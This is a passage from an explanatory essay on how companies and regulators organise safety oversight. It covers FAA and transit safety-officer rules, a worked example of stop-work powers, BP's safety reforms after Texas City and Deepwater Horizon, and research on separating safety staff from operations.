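Even this requirement took more than two decades to introduce. Flight Safety Foundation's *Consensus on Need for FAA Guidance Helps Propel Era* (2000) traces it to 1972, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that small commuter airlines have safety officers. The FAA replied that the director of operations would take on that role, which would have left the person in charge of the flights to check them. The FAA introduced the separate post for airlines in a rule published in December 1995.

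In October 1999 the main US pilots' union and two airline associations agreed on wording for FAA guidance. They wanted the director of safety to be "autonomous and separate from other departments" and to report directly to the chief executive. The FAA used almost the same words in a bulletin the next month, but added "to the greatest extent possible" and left compliance voluntary.

John Goglia, then a member of the NTSB, gave a reason for the direct line similar to Vaughan's. He said that airlines had become so vertically structured that departments did not communicate effectively until "the very top of the chain". By this argument, the director of safety should report to the chief executive because information from flying, maintenance and ground crews comes together only at that level.

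In the arrangement the FAA described in 2015, a large airline's safety department reports directly to the accountable executive. Each division also has a safety committee, usually led by its most senior manager, and a company-wide committee brings the division heads together with the top executives. The committees spread the work of sorting concerns among people who know the operation, but they also let division heads influence which of their divisions' problems go further, so the safety department's direct line is still useful. At a small airline, the director of safety may have no support staff.

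There is little evidence on how well these arrangements work. In the Flight Safety Foundation article, the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, said that several airlines had set up comprehensive safety programmes while others had lagged. He added that a safety department makes no difference unless the airline acts on its concerns. Goglia thought the rule seemed to be working, and an FAA official said the agency was not convinced that airlines had a compliance problem. These were officials' impressions from the first years of the rule.

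The FAA later identified 123 airline accidents from fiscal years 2001 through 2010 whose causes a safety management system could have mitigated. That estimate covers the whole system, including hazard analysis and staff training, so it does not show what direct access to the accountable executive would have achieved on its own.

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended Part 5 to charter and air-tour operators and to many aircraft manufacturers, partly because of a 2020 law and a review of Boeing's 737 MAX. Existing companies in these groups have until 28 May 2027 to comply. Manufacturers that hold both the design and production certificates for a product must also send the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential reports every six months, so the regulator can learn of some concerns even if the accountable executive ignores them.

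### The chief safety officer in public transit

US public transit has a more explicit rule in Part 673 of Title 49, which covers most transit agencies that receive federal money. eCFR's *Public Transportation Agency Safety Plans* (2024) defines a chief safety officer as an adequately trained person who is responsible for safety and reports directly to the chief executive or an equivalent officer. This person may not hold other operational or maintenance posts.

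The ban on holding other posts does not apply to agencies without rail. A city with hundreds of buses and no trains could therefore make its head of bus operations the chief safety officer. That person would report directly to the chief executive but would also check their own work, like the battery company's vice president who is also head of safety.

The rule also lets one person serve as both chief safety officer and accountable executive, who in transit must control or direct the agency's staff and capital spending. That person is then at both ends of the direct line. An earlier fact sheet, the Federal Transit Administration's *Chief Safety Officer/Safety Management System Executive*, gave rail agencies this option too. Combining the roles may make sense at an agency with a dozen minibuses, but at a large one it leaves nobody whose main job is to bring the chief executive unwelcome news.

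The definition does not cover who pays the rest of the safety staff. A transit agency could apparently meet it even if its rail and bus divisions funded the safety specialists who checked them, much as NASA's programmes did before the Columbia accident.

The Federal Transit Administration reissued the rule in April 2024. Its summary, *49 CFR Part 673 Changes April 2024* (2024), includes the same definition of the chief safety officer, including the direct line and the ban on operational posts. The 2024 rule also gives frontline workers a way to reach top management without going through that officer. Agencies serving urban areas of 200,000 people or more must have a safety committee with equal numbers of managers and frontline workers' representatives. If a union represents the workers, it chooses their representatives. The accountable executive is not allowed to settle disputes within the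 committee.

The agency must run a programme to reduce collisions, injuries and assaults on staff. If the committee recommends a measure for this programme on the basis of a risk assessment, the agency must add it to its safety plan and the accountable executive must carry it out. The accountable executive can refuse the committee's other recommendations, but must present a written explanation to both the committee and the board.

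Agencies must keep these records for at least three years and show them to federal or state officials on request. An auditor could therefore compare the reasons for a refusal with what happened afterwards.

The chief safety officer has no equivalent right to a written answer. The rule requires agencies to protect workers who report safety concerns, but it sets no special limits on the chief executive's power to dismiss the chief safety officer. At a large agency, an officer who wants written reasons for a refusal may do better by persuading the committee to make the recommendation.

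## The power to stop work, and who may override it

A direct line lets the head of safety warn the chief executive, but a warning alone does not stop a product from shipping. In the hypothetical battery company, the packs could ship while she waits for an answer unless she has the power to hold them.

### Five powers, from advice to veto

A company can give its safety department five main powers over a decision. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and applies each one to the battery launch.

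| Power | What it means for the launch | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| **Consultation** | The launch manager must ask for the safety department's view before he ships. | The launch manager, by ignoring the answer |
| **Objection on the record** | The department objects in writing, and the launch manager must reply in writing. | The launch manager, under his own name |
| **Required signature** | No pack ships until the head of safety signs the release form. | Anyone the company allows to sign in her place |
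| **Temporary stop** | The department halts the launch until someone senior decides. | The senior person, usually the chief executive |
| **Final veto** | The launch stays off unless the head of safety changes her mind. | Nobody in management |

Consulting safety staff helps a manager who does not know about a hazard. It does little to stop a manager who knows about the hazard and has decided to accept it, and it fails completely if nobody invites the safety staff, as happened before the Challenger launch.

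When an engineer's objection is recorded, the launch manager can still ship, but he must write down that he knew about the hot gas and why he went ahead. If a pack later catches fire, he cannot blame a misunderstanding, so ignoring the engineer becomes riskier for him. If the packs run for years without trouble, the same record shows that her alarm was false. The chief executive can also count the overrides and ask why one manager has twelve and another has none.

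When objections are recorded, safety staff can protect themselves by objecting to everything, and managers then learn to reply with a stock paragraph. People who fear that a lawyer will read the file may also settle the matter by phone, leaving no record.

A required signature keeps the packs in the warehouse until someone signs, rather than letting them ship unless someone objects. It also moves the burden of proof. During Columbia's last flight, engineers had to prove that the foam was dangerous, whereas a launch manager who needs a signature to ship packs has to show that they are safe. The power applies only at the points where the company requires a signature, and it has little effect if the vice president for products can sign instead.

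The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme uses approvals in this way. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied it as a model for the oil industry. According to the commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a technical authority has already approved, and a separate safety authority enforces the rules. These powers are strong but cover only the watertight hull and the systems that let a crew recover from flooding.

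Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. It set up SUBSAFE within 54 days of losing the USS Thresher and the 129 people aboard in 1963. By the time of the commission's report, it had lost no certified submarine. Submarines changed in many other ways over that period, so the approvals cannot explain all of the improvement.

A temporary stop suits work already under way, such as drilling a well. Because it costs money from the first hour, the senior person has a reason to decide quickly, whereas a memo can go unread. A company can also give individual workers the power to stop work. The president of Shell Oil told the commission that Shell encourages workers to call for a halt when something looks wrong, and gives awards to "Goal Zero Heroes" who do.

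The strength of a temporary stop depends on who can lift it. If the vice president for products can restart the battery launch, operations is overriding an objection to its own work. The decision should go to the lowest-ranking person with authority over both safety and operations, who at the battery company is the chief executive. If a stop lapses after a day without a decision, the chief executive can also override it by doing nothing.

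A chief executive who can dismiss the head of safety can get around even a final veto by appointing someone more agreeable. If the veto really is final, though, its holder has little reason to think about the harm a delay causes.

### The stopping threshold

An example with invented numbers shows why the two sides disagree. Suppose delaying a launch costs $20 million and removes all danger of an accident that would cost $10 billion. If the chance of an accident without the delay is *p*, launching on schedule costs *p* × $10 billion on average. Delaying is cheaper on average when *p* is above 0.2%, or one in 500.

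The launch manager may not take the full $10 billion into account. He misses his bonus this spring if the packs are late, but a fire might come years later, when he has moved to another job, and it would mostly hurt residents and shareholders. If he counts only a tenth of the harm, he treats an accident as a $1 billion loss and stops work only when the chance of one is above 2%.

A safety office has the opposite bias because it takes the blame for a fire but does not lose sales when work stops. If it counts only a tenth of the cost of delay, it treats a stop as costing $2 million and stops work whenever the chance of a fire is above 0.02%.

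| Chance of an accident | Average cost of going ahead | Operations | Someone who weighs both costs in full | Safety office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 0.1% | $10 million | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stops |
| 1% | $100 million | Goes ahead | Stops | Stops |
| 3% | $300 million | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Between 0.02% and 2%, the outcome depends on who decides. Both sides can be honest, agree about the hazard and still reach opposite answers.

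At worst, the safety office would mistakenly spend $20 million to avoid an average loss of $2 million, while operations would mistakenly save $20 million by accepting an average loss of almost $200 million. This difference favours giving the safety office a strong power to stop work.

But small risks may be far more common than large ones. If the company makes 100 such decisions a year and each carries a 0.05% chance of an accident, a safety office with a final veto would stop all 100. The delays would cost $2 billion a year, while the accidents they prevented would have cost an average of $500 million a year.

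A temporary stop is meant to prevent both unsafe work and needlessly long stoppages. The safety office can halt work at its own low threshold, and someone who bears the consequences of delays and accidents then decides whether it resumes. The chief executive is the obvious choice because she is responsible for sales and safety.

She may still not weigh them equally. Her bonus may depend on this year's profit, she may expect to retire before an accident happens, and much of the $10 billion could fall on people outside the company. If she counts only a quarter of the harm, her threshold is 0.8%, and she will lift some stops that should have stayed in place. Her override decisions therefore depend on her pay and tenure as well as her judgement.

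The calculation also assumes that six more weeks of testing would eliminate the chance of a fire and that someone knows what that chance is. If testing only halved it, the correct threshold would double to 0.4%. The battery engineer cannot say whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%, so each side can pick the estimate that suits it. When nobody can settle the number, the outcome depends on whether the packs ship by default or wait until someone signs.

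Occidental faced this choice on Piper Alpha, its oil platform in the North Sea. According to an account published by the National Academies, the company typically shut the platform for three to six weeks in summer to test and recertify its safety valves. In 1988 the demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high for the company to consider closing it, so it tried to do the work while production continued. The cost of a shutdown was easier to foresee than the chance of an explosion. Explosions that July killed 165 crew members and 2 rescuers.

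### BP and the Texas City refinery

BP changed its safety organisation after one disaster, suffered a worse one, and then gave its safety staff the power to intervene.

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. According to the Oil Spill Commission, the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that the equipment that caused the blast was of a 1950s type. BP had considered removing it in 2002 but kept it, partly because of cost pressure. The board also found that BP had sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the refinery was in disrepair, and that managers did not encourage people to report bad news.

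The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP in August 2005 to set up an independent panel (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*). BP formed and paid for a panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. Its members included Nancy Leveson, co-author of the MIT study of the Columbia accident, and Frank "Skip" Bowman, a former head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, reported in January 2007.

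According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries. It mainly criticized process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous material. BP had improved its record on personal safety, which covers slips, falls and other individual injuries. As Izundu reported for the Oil & Gas Journal, the company mistakenly took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

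A power to stop work would have done little about that mistake, because a safety officer watching the injury rate would have seen it improving and had no reason to stop work.

The panel also criticised BP's chief executive, John Browne, for concentrating on the environment and neglecting refinery safety (MarketWatch, 2007). In hindsight, it believed, the refineries would probably have performed better if he had led on process safety as he had on the environment. Browne was also the person who would have settled any serious dispute between safety staff and refinery managers.

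BP named a new safety chief after Texas City. Tony Hayward, who replaced Browne as CEO in 2007, promised to focus "like a laser" on safety. In 2008 the company launched its operating management system, a common set of safety rules and procedures.

An independent expert recommended by the panel monitored progress. He reported that the refineries had met virtually all of their 2009 milestones on schedule but that much work remained. His job covered the US refineries and the executives and directors above them, but the next disaster was a blowout at an offshore well. BP's Gulf of Mexico business finished moving to the new operating system in December 2009, four months before the blowout.

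### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton did the cementing meant to seal the well.

The crew was closing the well so that the rig could leave. The Interior Department's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* lists decisions by BP that added risk and may have contributed to the cement's failure, including its decision to rely on a single cement barrier during this work. The cement had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests, and Halliburton's managers on shore apparently let the job proceed without first getting good results.

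The Oil Spill Commission concluded that people at the three companies made a series of decisions that saved time and money without fully appreciating the risks. People on the rig often did not know how much the well's safety depended on the decision they were making. Oberon Houston, an engineer who had worked on one of BP's North Sea platforms, said cost control had produced a similar result there. "No one's ever asked to cut corners," he told the commission, but it often ended up that way.

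Larry Dickerson, the chief executive of a rival drilling company, said that Transocean should have used its power to shut down BP's operation before the blowout. Oil Change International quoted him as saying that the drilling company sits there "with its hands on the brake". Dickerson was judging a competitor after the event, but he also explained why a driller might hesitate to stop work: "Our customers push us."

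A survey of Transocean's crew a few weeks earlier suggests two further reasons why workers may not use a power to stop work. Of those surveyed, 46% felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and workers will not stop a job if they expect punishment for it. The reviewers also thought that front-line crews probably believed they knew about all the hazards when they did not, and workers cannot stop a job over a danger they have not noticed.

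By the end of 2010, BP had spent $17.7 billion on its response, according to its *Sustainability Review 2010*. At that cost, a $20 million delay would have paid for itself if it had eliminated a disaster risk of just over 0.1%.

### A safety department with the power to intervene

Bob Dudley announced a new safety department on 29 September 2010, two days before he replaced Hayward as chief executive. The Safety and Operational Risk function, or S&OR, would have "authority to intervene in all aspects of BP's technical activities" (BP, 2010). Its head, Mark Bly, would report directly to Dudley. S&OR would set common standards, audit compliance and place its own experts inside operating units, including refineries and exploration projects.

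Bly had led BP's internal investigation of the blowout and already ran its safety and operational integrity division (Smith, 2010). A BP spokesman told Claims Journal (2010) that Bly's role would be stronger than those of earlier safety chiefs because his representatives in each business unit would have the authority to intervene.

Those representatives were embedded safety staff, meaning specialists who work day to day inside an operating team, whoever they report to. Many had previously reported to local business leaders. Under the new arrangement, they kept working in the operating teams but reported through Bly's chain of command.

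The department had more than 500 specialists by June 2011. BP's *Sustainability Review 2011* put the number at close to 600 and described recruits from nuclear energy, chemicals and the military. Line managers remained accountable for running their operations safely.

BP's descriptions leave some doubt about who could stop a job. A spokesman quoted in Claims Journal said the representatives in each unit had that authority. The Wall Street Journal (2010) described staff who found a breach of standards going straight to Bly, "who has the operational authority to stop it". The difference would matter on a rig at night, when a specialist might have only minutes to act and might not be able to reach Bly in London.

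BP's announcement did not mention who could overrule Bly. Presumably Dudley could, since Bly reported to him, and Bly's power would then be a temporary stop rather than a final veto. The announcement also split exploration and production, until then one division under a single boss, into three units whose heads reported to Dudley, so the people running the wells gained a direct line to him as well.

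BP argued that these procedures would have prevented the blowout because safety specialists could have vetoed decisions on the rig. That is possible but hard to establish. Bly's staff were to check work against common standards, but for some of the critical decisions there was little to check against. The commission found no meaningful federal rules on testing cement or on the pressure test that shows whether oil and gas can leak into a well. BP's own investigation made 26 drilling recommendations, including some on cement and pressure testing. A specialist with no deadline might have asked better questions on 20 April, but would first have needed to recognise the danger.

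Critics on the Gulf Coast and in Congress pointed out that BP had made similar promises after Texas City. Nigel Bowker, a former BP safety manager, called the change positive but told the Journal that it needed enough staff, resources and attention from management.

BP also tried to change how its managers weighed risk. By 2011 it had made safety a key indicator of individual performance, and staff set priorities for their own contribution to it. In the invented calculation, a manager whose pay makes him feel a fifth of the harm instead of a tenth will stop work at 1% rather than 2%. That narrows the gap between operations and safety, so the chief executive has fewer disputes to settle.

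### How BP used the power

By June 2011 S&OR was fully operational, and Dudley described early results (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). BP had shut down a production platform to repair its firefighting water pumps and closed a producing field to work on its pipelines. It had also turned away drilling rigs that did not meet its standards, or was negotiating changes to them.

These stops cost BP money and dealt with the kind of hazard that the Baker Panel had accused it of neglecting. But Dudley said "we" and did not identify who ordered each shutdown or say whether the local managers objected, so the stops don't show whether safety staff could overrule a manager who disagreed. Better evidence would be a count of the stops that safety staff requested, the ones that managers resisted and the ones that Bly or Dudley refused.

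BP's leak figures do not settle the question either. The company counted 658 leaks of oil, gas or other material from its equipment in 2008, 418 in 2010 and 361 in 2011. The number fell by 36% in the two years before most of Bly's staff took up their posts, and by another 14% in 2011.

The Oil Spill Commission published its report in January 2011, when BP was only beginning to send these staff to its operations, so its findings describe the company before the change. Rusch, in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, quotes the commission's conclusion that mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean showed such systematic failures in managing risk that they cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. BP replied that S&OR would provide "independent oversight of operational decisions involving safety" (ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*).

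The commission stressed that a commitment to safety must come from the chief executive and the board. The Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball* argues that the commission should have examined them more closely, because failures of governance at the highest levels can also lead to catastrophe. This criticism is relevant to S&OR, whose authority depended on Dudley's support.

Dudley sent mixed signals about safety. In October 2010, in his first public address as chief executive, he said he did not believe that BP had a safety problem, according to ProPublica's *The Questions BP Didn't Answer* (2010). Fortune's *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011) described a sign at the London headquarters, which Hayward had put up as a symbol, that still counted the "safe days worked" there, 1,167 of them by 3 November. The sign measured the safety of office workers, much as BP had once judged its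 refineries by their injury rates. Yet within months Dudley was also shutting down a producing field, a signal that cost BP more than a speech did.

### What became of the safety department

In February 2016 BP moved responsibility for safety and operational risk to a new deputy chief executive, Lamar McKay. He had run Upstream, the division that explores for and produces oil and gas, since 2013. His new duties also included strategy, long-term planning, technology and corporate governance (BP, 2016). McKay understood the hazards of drilling, but he now had several other jobs besides safety, and the first wells whose risks he had to judge were ones he had overseen himself.

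In February 2020, BP's new chief executive, Bernard Looney, dismantled the company's old divisions and put the safety and operational risk team inside a new group called Innovation & Engineering. Natural Gas World's *BP Restructures for Net-Zero Carbon Future* reports that this group would also invest in new ideas and house the company's engineers. The group was separate from Production & Operations, so the safety team kept some distance from the people who ran the platforms, but its concerns now reached the chief executive through someone who also had to find profitable inventions.

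When BP later trimmed its executive team, it named five supporting functions, none of them safety: finance; technology; legal; people and culture; and strategy, sustainability and ventures (London South East, *BP trims executive team in operational restructuring*). In June 2026 a new chief executive, Meg O'Neill, replaced Looney's structure with one organised around two operating segments, partly to speed up decisions (Rigzone, *BP CEO Shakes Up Structure*, 2026).

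BP's safety staff may have kept their power to intervene despite these moves, because a team's powers can stay the same when its place on the organisation chart changes. But the moves show how easily a company can alter the arrangement. Dudley created S&OR by his own decision as chief executive, and his successors could move it the same way. A US airline has less freedom because federal regulation requires it to have a director of safety.

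## What separation costs: lost information and shifted responsibility

In the invented battery company, the engineer knew about the hot gas because she was running the test when the packs vented it. Suppose that before the test, the company had moved her to a safety department at headquarters, with its own budget and a head who reports to the chief executive. The launch manager could no longer affect her pay. But factory technicians would run the fast-charging tests, and she would read about them in a monthly summary that the launch manager's staff wrote. Her department could reach the chief executive within hours, but it might not know about the gas.

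A separate safety department can hear about hazards late. The people in the factory may also come to think of safety as the department's job instead of their own.

### Four requirements that conflict

After the Columbia accident, congressional staff checking NASA's reform plans asked Woods how to design a safety organisation. He began by asking why the job is so hard and arrived at four requirements, which he calls the "4 I's".

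| Requirement | What Woods means by it | At the battery company |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | The safety organisation challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk. It has its own funding, and its leaders answer to someone outside the normal chain of command. | The launch manager does not control the engineer's pay or her test budget. |
| **Involved** | It takes part in everyday decisions, for example by owning technical standards, granting waivers and reviewing whether a launch is ready. | The engineer helps to decide whether the packs are ready to ship. |
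| **Informed** | It gathers its own information about how the company really works and what is changing. | She watches tests and talks to technicians. |
| **Informative** | It uses that information to show where the company is weak and to direct money and effort there. | She shows that the test rig cannot tell a bad cell from a bad design, and pays for a better rig. |

Woods says these requirements conflict. An engineer who works beside the launch team every day learns what is going on, but she comes to depend on the team's goodwill and may start to see the packs as the team does. If she keeps her distance, she can question the team more freely but knows less about what to question. Woods therefore wants a "quasi-independent" group that is separate enough to challenge decisions and close enough to know how the work is going. He writes that keeping statistics from afar is not enough.

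Woods describes how a safety organisation loses touch with operations. Its questions slow production, so managers come to see it as a threat. They leave it out of important decisions, keep it away from the work and give it irrelevant things to count. Its next warning is then less well informed and easier to dismiss. A direct line to the chief executive doesn't prevent this, and Woods thinks it can make things worse, because a safety organisation whose main asset is its influence with top management can end up "quite disconnected from operations".

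He calls the result "cold water and an empty gun". The safety staff pour cold water on production by raising doubts, but have nothing to offer when managers ask how to deal with those doubts within their budget and deadline. At the battery company, the launch manager might ask whether there is any safe way to ship by 1 March. An engineer who knows the charging system well could suggest shipping the packs with fast charging switched off until the tests are finished, but one who knows only the monthly summary can do little except repeat her request for six more weeks.

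Woods proposes giving the safety organisation enough money to help as well as object, for example by paying for training in how to respond to unexpected events. He admits that this asks a lot of a company's leaders, who must fund a group whose role is to question their decisions. They must also spend the most on it when production pressure is highest and they feel least able to afford it. They may be willing after an accident, but he expects their willingness to fade as the memory does.

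His chapter bases its argument on accident reports and doesn't test rival designs. But there is good reason to expect distance to hide hazards, because people often don't work the way the written procedure describes. Suppose the battery technicians pause a fast-charging test whenever a pack gets hot, because a failed test puts the rig out of action for a day. The procedure doesn't mention pauses, and the report shows that every pack passed. Anyone in the room would notice the pauses, but nobody at headquarters could learn about them from the report.

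The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), an Australian literature review, summarises an article by Woods, David Provan and colleagues. They argued that no set of rules can cover every situation, so workers will always adapt, and safety staff should help them do so safely. That requires a close connection with frontline work and the trust of the people who do it. A department that visits twice a year to check compliance is unlikely to have either.

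The same review cites evidence that safety staff are often marginalised. In a French survey, 44% of safety professionals said they were excluded from management committee meetings, and 45% felt isolated in their organisation. Researchers in Québec found that managers regularly asked safety staff about technical matters but rarely about strategic ones, such as which machinery to buy. These findings don't measure the effect of a separate department, since low rank would also keep people out of meetings. A direct line to the CEO could help with low rank, but it would not help the engineer notice a paused test.

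### When safety becomes someone else's job

When safety staff move out of operations, responsibility for safety can move with them. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017), in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, reviewed more than 100 publications on what shapes the work of safety professionals. They favour having the most senior safety professional report to the chief executive. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, they also see advantages in placing safety staff outside the operational chain, where they can challenge line managers more effectively and are harder to disregard. But the staff are then further from the work and may not be available when someone is making a decision.

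An older paper by the safety researcher Andrew Hale distinguishes three roles that a safety professional can take. An expert knows more about a hazard than the manager does. A coordinator handles safety because the manager lacks the time. A controller checks on safety because the company doesn't trust managers to attend to it unprompted.

A safety professional who acts as a coordinator makes it easy for managers to stop thinking about safety and regard it as "someone else's job". One who acts as a controller may start blaming people, and managers may become evasive. Evasive managers pass on less information, so a department that polices operations can miss the hazards it was meant to find. The international network that wrote a standard description of the profession deliberately avoided the term "safety manager" because it suggests that line managers can hand over responsibility for safety.

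The political scientist Scott Sagan described a similar problem with guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more of them. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that extra guards can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. He identified three ways in which redundancy, or having a second safeguard in case another fails, can backfire.

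In a common-mode error, one fault makes several safeguards fail at once. At the battery company, this would happen if the factory and the safety department both relied on the same faulty temperature sensor. Social shirking means people do less because they expect others to cover for them, as when a technician skips an inspection that the safety department will repeat. With overcompensation, people who feel better protected take bigger risks. The launch manager might agree to an earlier delivery date because a department is now looking for faults. Some research on banks' risk officers suggests a similar effect.

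An example with invented numbers shows how much shirking it takes to cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose the factory's inspections miss 10% of dangerous faults, and a new safety department inspects the same packs and catches 80% of those. If the factory stays as careful as before, 2% of faults get past both checks. But the factory's inspectors may relax, and the department may also catch fewer faults if it works mainly from the factory's reports. The table shows the share of faults that reach customers.

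| Faults the factory misses | Well-informed department, which catches 80% of them | Poorly informed department, which catches 50% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as careful as before) | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% |
| 40% | 8% | 20% |

Without a safety department, 10% of faults reached customers. The well-informed department still lowers that share when the factory misses four times as many faults as it used to. The poorly informed one makes no difference once the factory misses twice as many, and beyond that point more faults reach customers than if the department had never existed. The two costs of separation therefore compound, because the less a department knows about the work, the less shirking it takes to cancel out its benefit.

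In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Navid Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode errors could make the system backfire, and shirking made their effect worse. Overcompensation did not cause backfiring in the simulation. The result depends on how he modelled the guards, so it supports Sagan's reasoning but doesn't show how often backfiring happens in a real plant.

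Matthew Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that such effects show only that a plant needs to think carefully about the number of guards, not that adding guards brings no substantial benefit. The same limit applies to safety departments, and the comparison is also looser there because a factory and a safety department can have different jobs, unlike two guards at one gate. If the factory must submit evidence that each design is safe and the department judges that evidence, a factory that relaxes will submit weak evidence and the department will send it back.

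A company can also watch for shirking by counting the faults that the safety department finds but the factory should have found. If the count rises while the packs stay the same, the factory has probably started relying on the department to find them. The launch manager would need to be accountable for that count.

### Solid lines, dotted lines and who writes the appraisal

The usual remedy for both problems is to embed safety staff in operations but have them report through a separate chain of command, as BP did after Deepwater Horizon. They stay informed by working there every day, and the separate reporting line is supposed to keep them independent. Hopkins is the best-known advocate of this arrangement.

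Hopkins (2019), in *Organising for Safety*, argues that campaigns to win "hearts and minds" seldom change how a company behaves, because its culture comes from its structure. In his view, a decentralised structure lets profit and production take precedence over safety. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019) called the book a radical departure from his earlier writing on culture.

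In a decentralised company, each site makes its own decisions and its safety staff report to the site's manager, while in a centralised one, specialists at headquarters make the decisions. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that centralising can overload senior managers with decisions and cause delays. Many companies therefore use a matrix, in which a safety specialist reports to both a manager at the site and one in the corporate safety department.

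On an organisation chart, a solid line usually leads to the boss who chooses the specialist, sets her goals and judges her performance, while a dotted line leads to someone who gets her reports and gives advice. Monteiro and colleagues observe that a matrix with two equal bosses rarely lasts, because it confuses people and one boss ends up with most of the power. Money is part of the reason, but people also want their boss's approval and want to feel that they are making a valuable contribution.

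Suppose the battery company now has three factories, each with a safety specialist. In March the specialist at the second factory holds back 200 packs, and the factory misses its target. The head of safety thinks she did excellent work. The factory manager writes that she lacks commercial awareness. If the solid line runs to the factory manager, his opinion decides her bonus, and the specialists at the other two factories will hear about it.

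Moving the solid line to the head of safety settles who decides, but to appraise the specialist fairly, the head still needs information from the factory manager, whom the specialist checks. The manager has seen her at work all year, while the head has seen her reports and perhaps met her six times. The company could let the manager comment on whether she is available and explains herself clearly, but not on her findings. The head could judge those by reviewing a sample of her decisions, including ones in which she raised no objection.

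Bonuses can compromise a safety specialist's independence even if she has a solid reporting line to the head of safety. If her bonus depends on the factory's output, holding back 200 packs costs her money whoever appraises her. Hopkins told Trish Kerin (2024), in *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much*, that he would bar specialists from any bonus for production, profit or cost reduction. Promotion needs attention too, because a specialist who hopes to run a factory has a reason to please the people who run them.

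### What happened at one oil company

Monteiro and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which the solid line ran to the local boss. They did their fieldwork in 2016 and 2017 in the exploration and production business of an unnamed oil and gas company. Its most senior safety post was two levels below the chief executive, inside the division for corporate services. The company recognised the problem and drew a dotted line from the head of health, safety and environment to the chief executive. It also drew dotted lines from the safety managers at its operating units to the corporate safety department, but those managers still answered to their unit's general manager.

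At about the same time, the company centralised its human resources staff. Local HR managers answered to headquarters and had only a dotted line to the site. The company evidently knew how to centralise a function but chose not to centralise safety.

If one of its operating units disliked an answer from the process safety experts in the exploration and production business, the unit could ask the expert in the corporate department. The experts had to compare notes informally to avoid contradicting each other.

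The study describes three episodes. Two production facilities each lost the backup pump for the same kind of safety system. Staff at one facility decided that the loss increased the risk, carried out an analysis and paid for an expensive temporary supply. Staff at the other filled in a form, concluded that nothing had changed and kept producing without the backup for almost two months. Neither the corporate safety department nor the business's own process safety experts took part in that decision. The regulator shut the second facility until it repaired the pump or assessed the risk properly.

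In the other failure, a gas fire severely injured two operators. The company's senior engineers had written a standard for a type of work on oil wells, and a revised version required crews always to separate out the gas, which they were meant to burn in a flare. But the local business unit could approve its own waivers. Without consulting those engineers, it let crews release the gas into the air as long as they monitored it with portable detectors. It approved three similar waivers in two months. On the day of the accident nobody monitored the gas, and a cloud of it caught fire two hours after work began.

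The third episode ended better. Two senior managers wanted to hear bad news about maintenance shutdowns and asked the corporate safety department to look for it. The department's expert found that crews were removing and replacing bolts on pipes still under pressure, following a procedure that left out important parts of an engineering standard. The two managers stopped the practice at once, although the delay was expensive. The safety managers at the sites, who worked for the people in charge of the schedule, had not questioned the practice.

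These episodes suggest that being close to the work is not enough. The local safety staff were in the right place to see the bolts, but an outsider with access to senior managers had to stop the practice. She was there only because two managers had invited her department in. Some of the trouble also came from a lack of skill, which a new reporting line does not fix. The facility that handled its broken pump well had the same structure as the one that did not. Monteiro and colleagues chose the episodes to illustrate their argument.

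In a companion paper, Monteiro and colleagues propose embedded experts with an independent line to the top of the company. Hopkins told Kerin that this design significantly improved process safety at BP, but he gave no figures, and BP's leak counts do not isolate its effect.

Elsewhere the evidence is thin. The Campbell Institute's *Considerations for Designing an Optimal EHS Organizational Structure* (2024) notes that researchers have studied leadership, culture and resources more often than structure. The Safety and Health Innovation Network found one construction study that compared accident rates, by the American researcher Jimmie Hinze in 2002. In that study, projects had more accidents on average when the safety professional reported to the site manager than when they reported to a senior safety manager or to head office.

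That supports a separate reporting line, but companies that give safety staff a line to head office may differ in other ways, such as size or money for training. Accident rates on building sites also mostly reflect injuries to individuals, and BP learned not to use those to judge the risk of an explosion. RMIT University's *The role of the health and safety professional in the construction industry* describes a research project that directly compares safety staff who belong full time to a building project and report to its manager with those who advise the project from outside and report to a senior safety professional.

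The comparison could show how much independence helps when it also distances safety staff from the operations team. It will not test Hopkins's design, because neither arrangement has safety staff work in the team but report to someone outside it.

A specialist can also lose her independence without any threat to her pay. The Safety and Health Innovation Network describes safety staff who become "captured" by the project manager they report to and spend their time on paperwork that protects the manager. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety professionals at work and found that administrative and social tasks took up most of their effort. The professionals found it harder to change physical conditions, and they often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. Reporting to someone outside the project would not correct these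 problems if that person asked only for completed forms.

### Boeing's checkers on the company payroll

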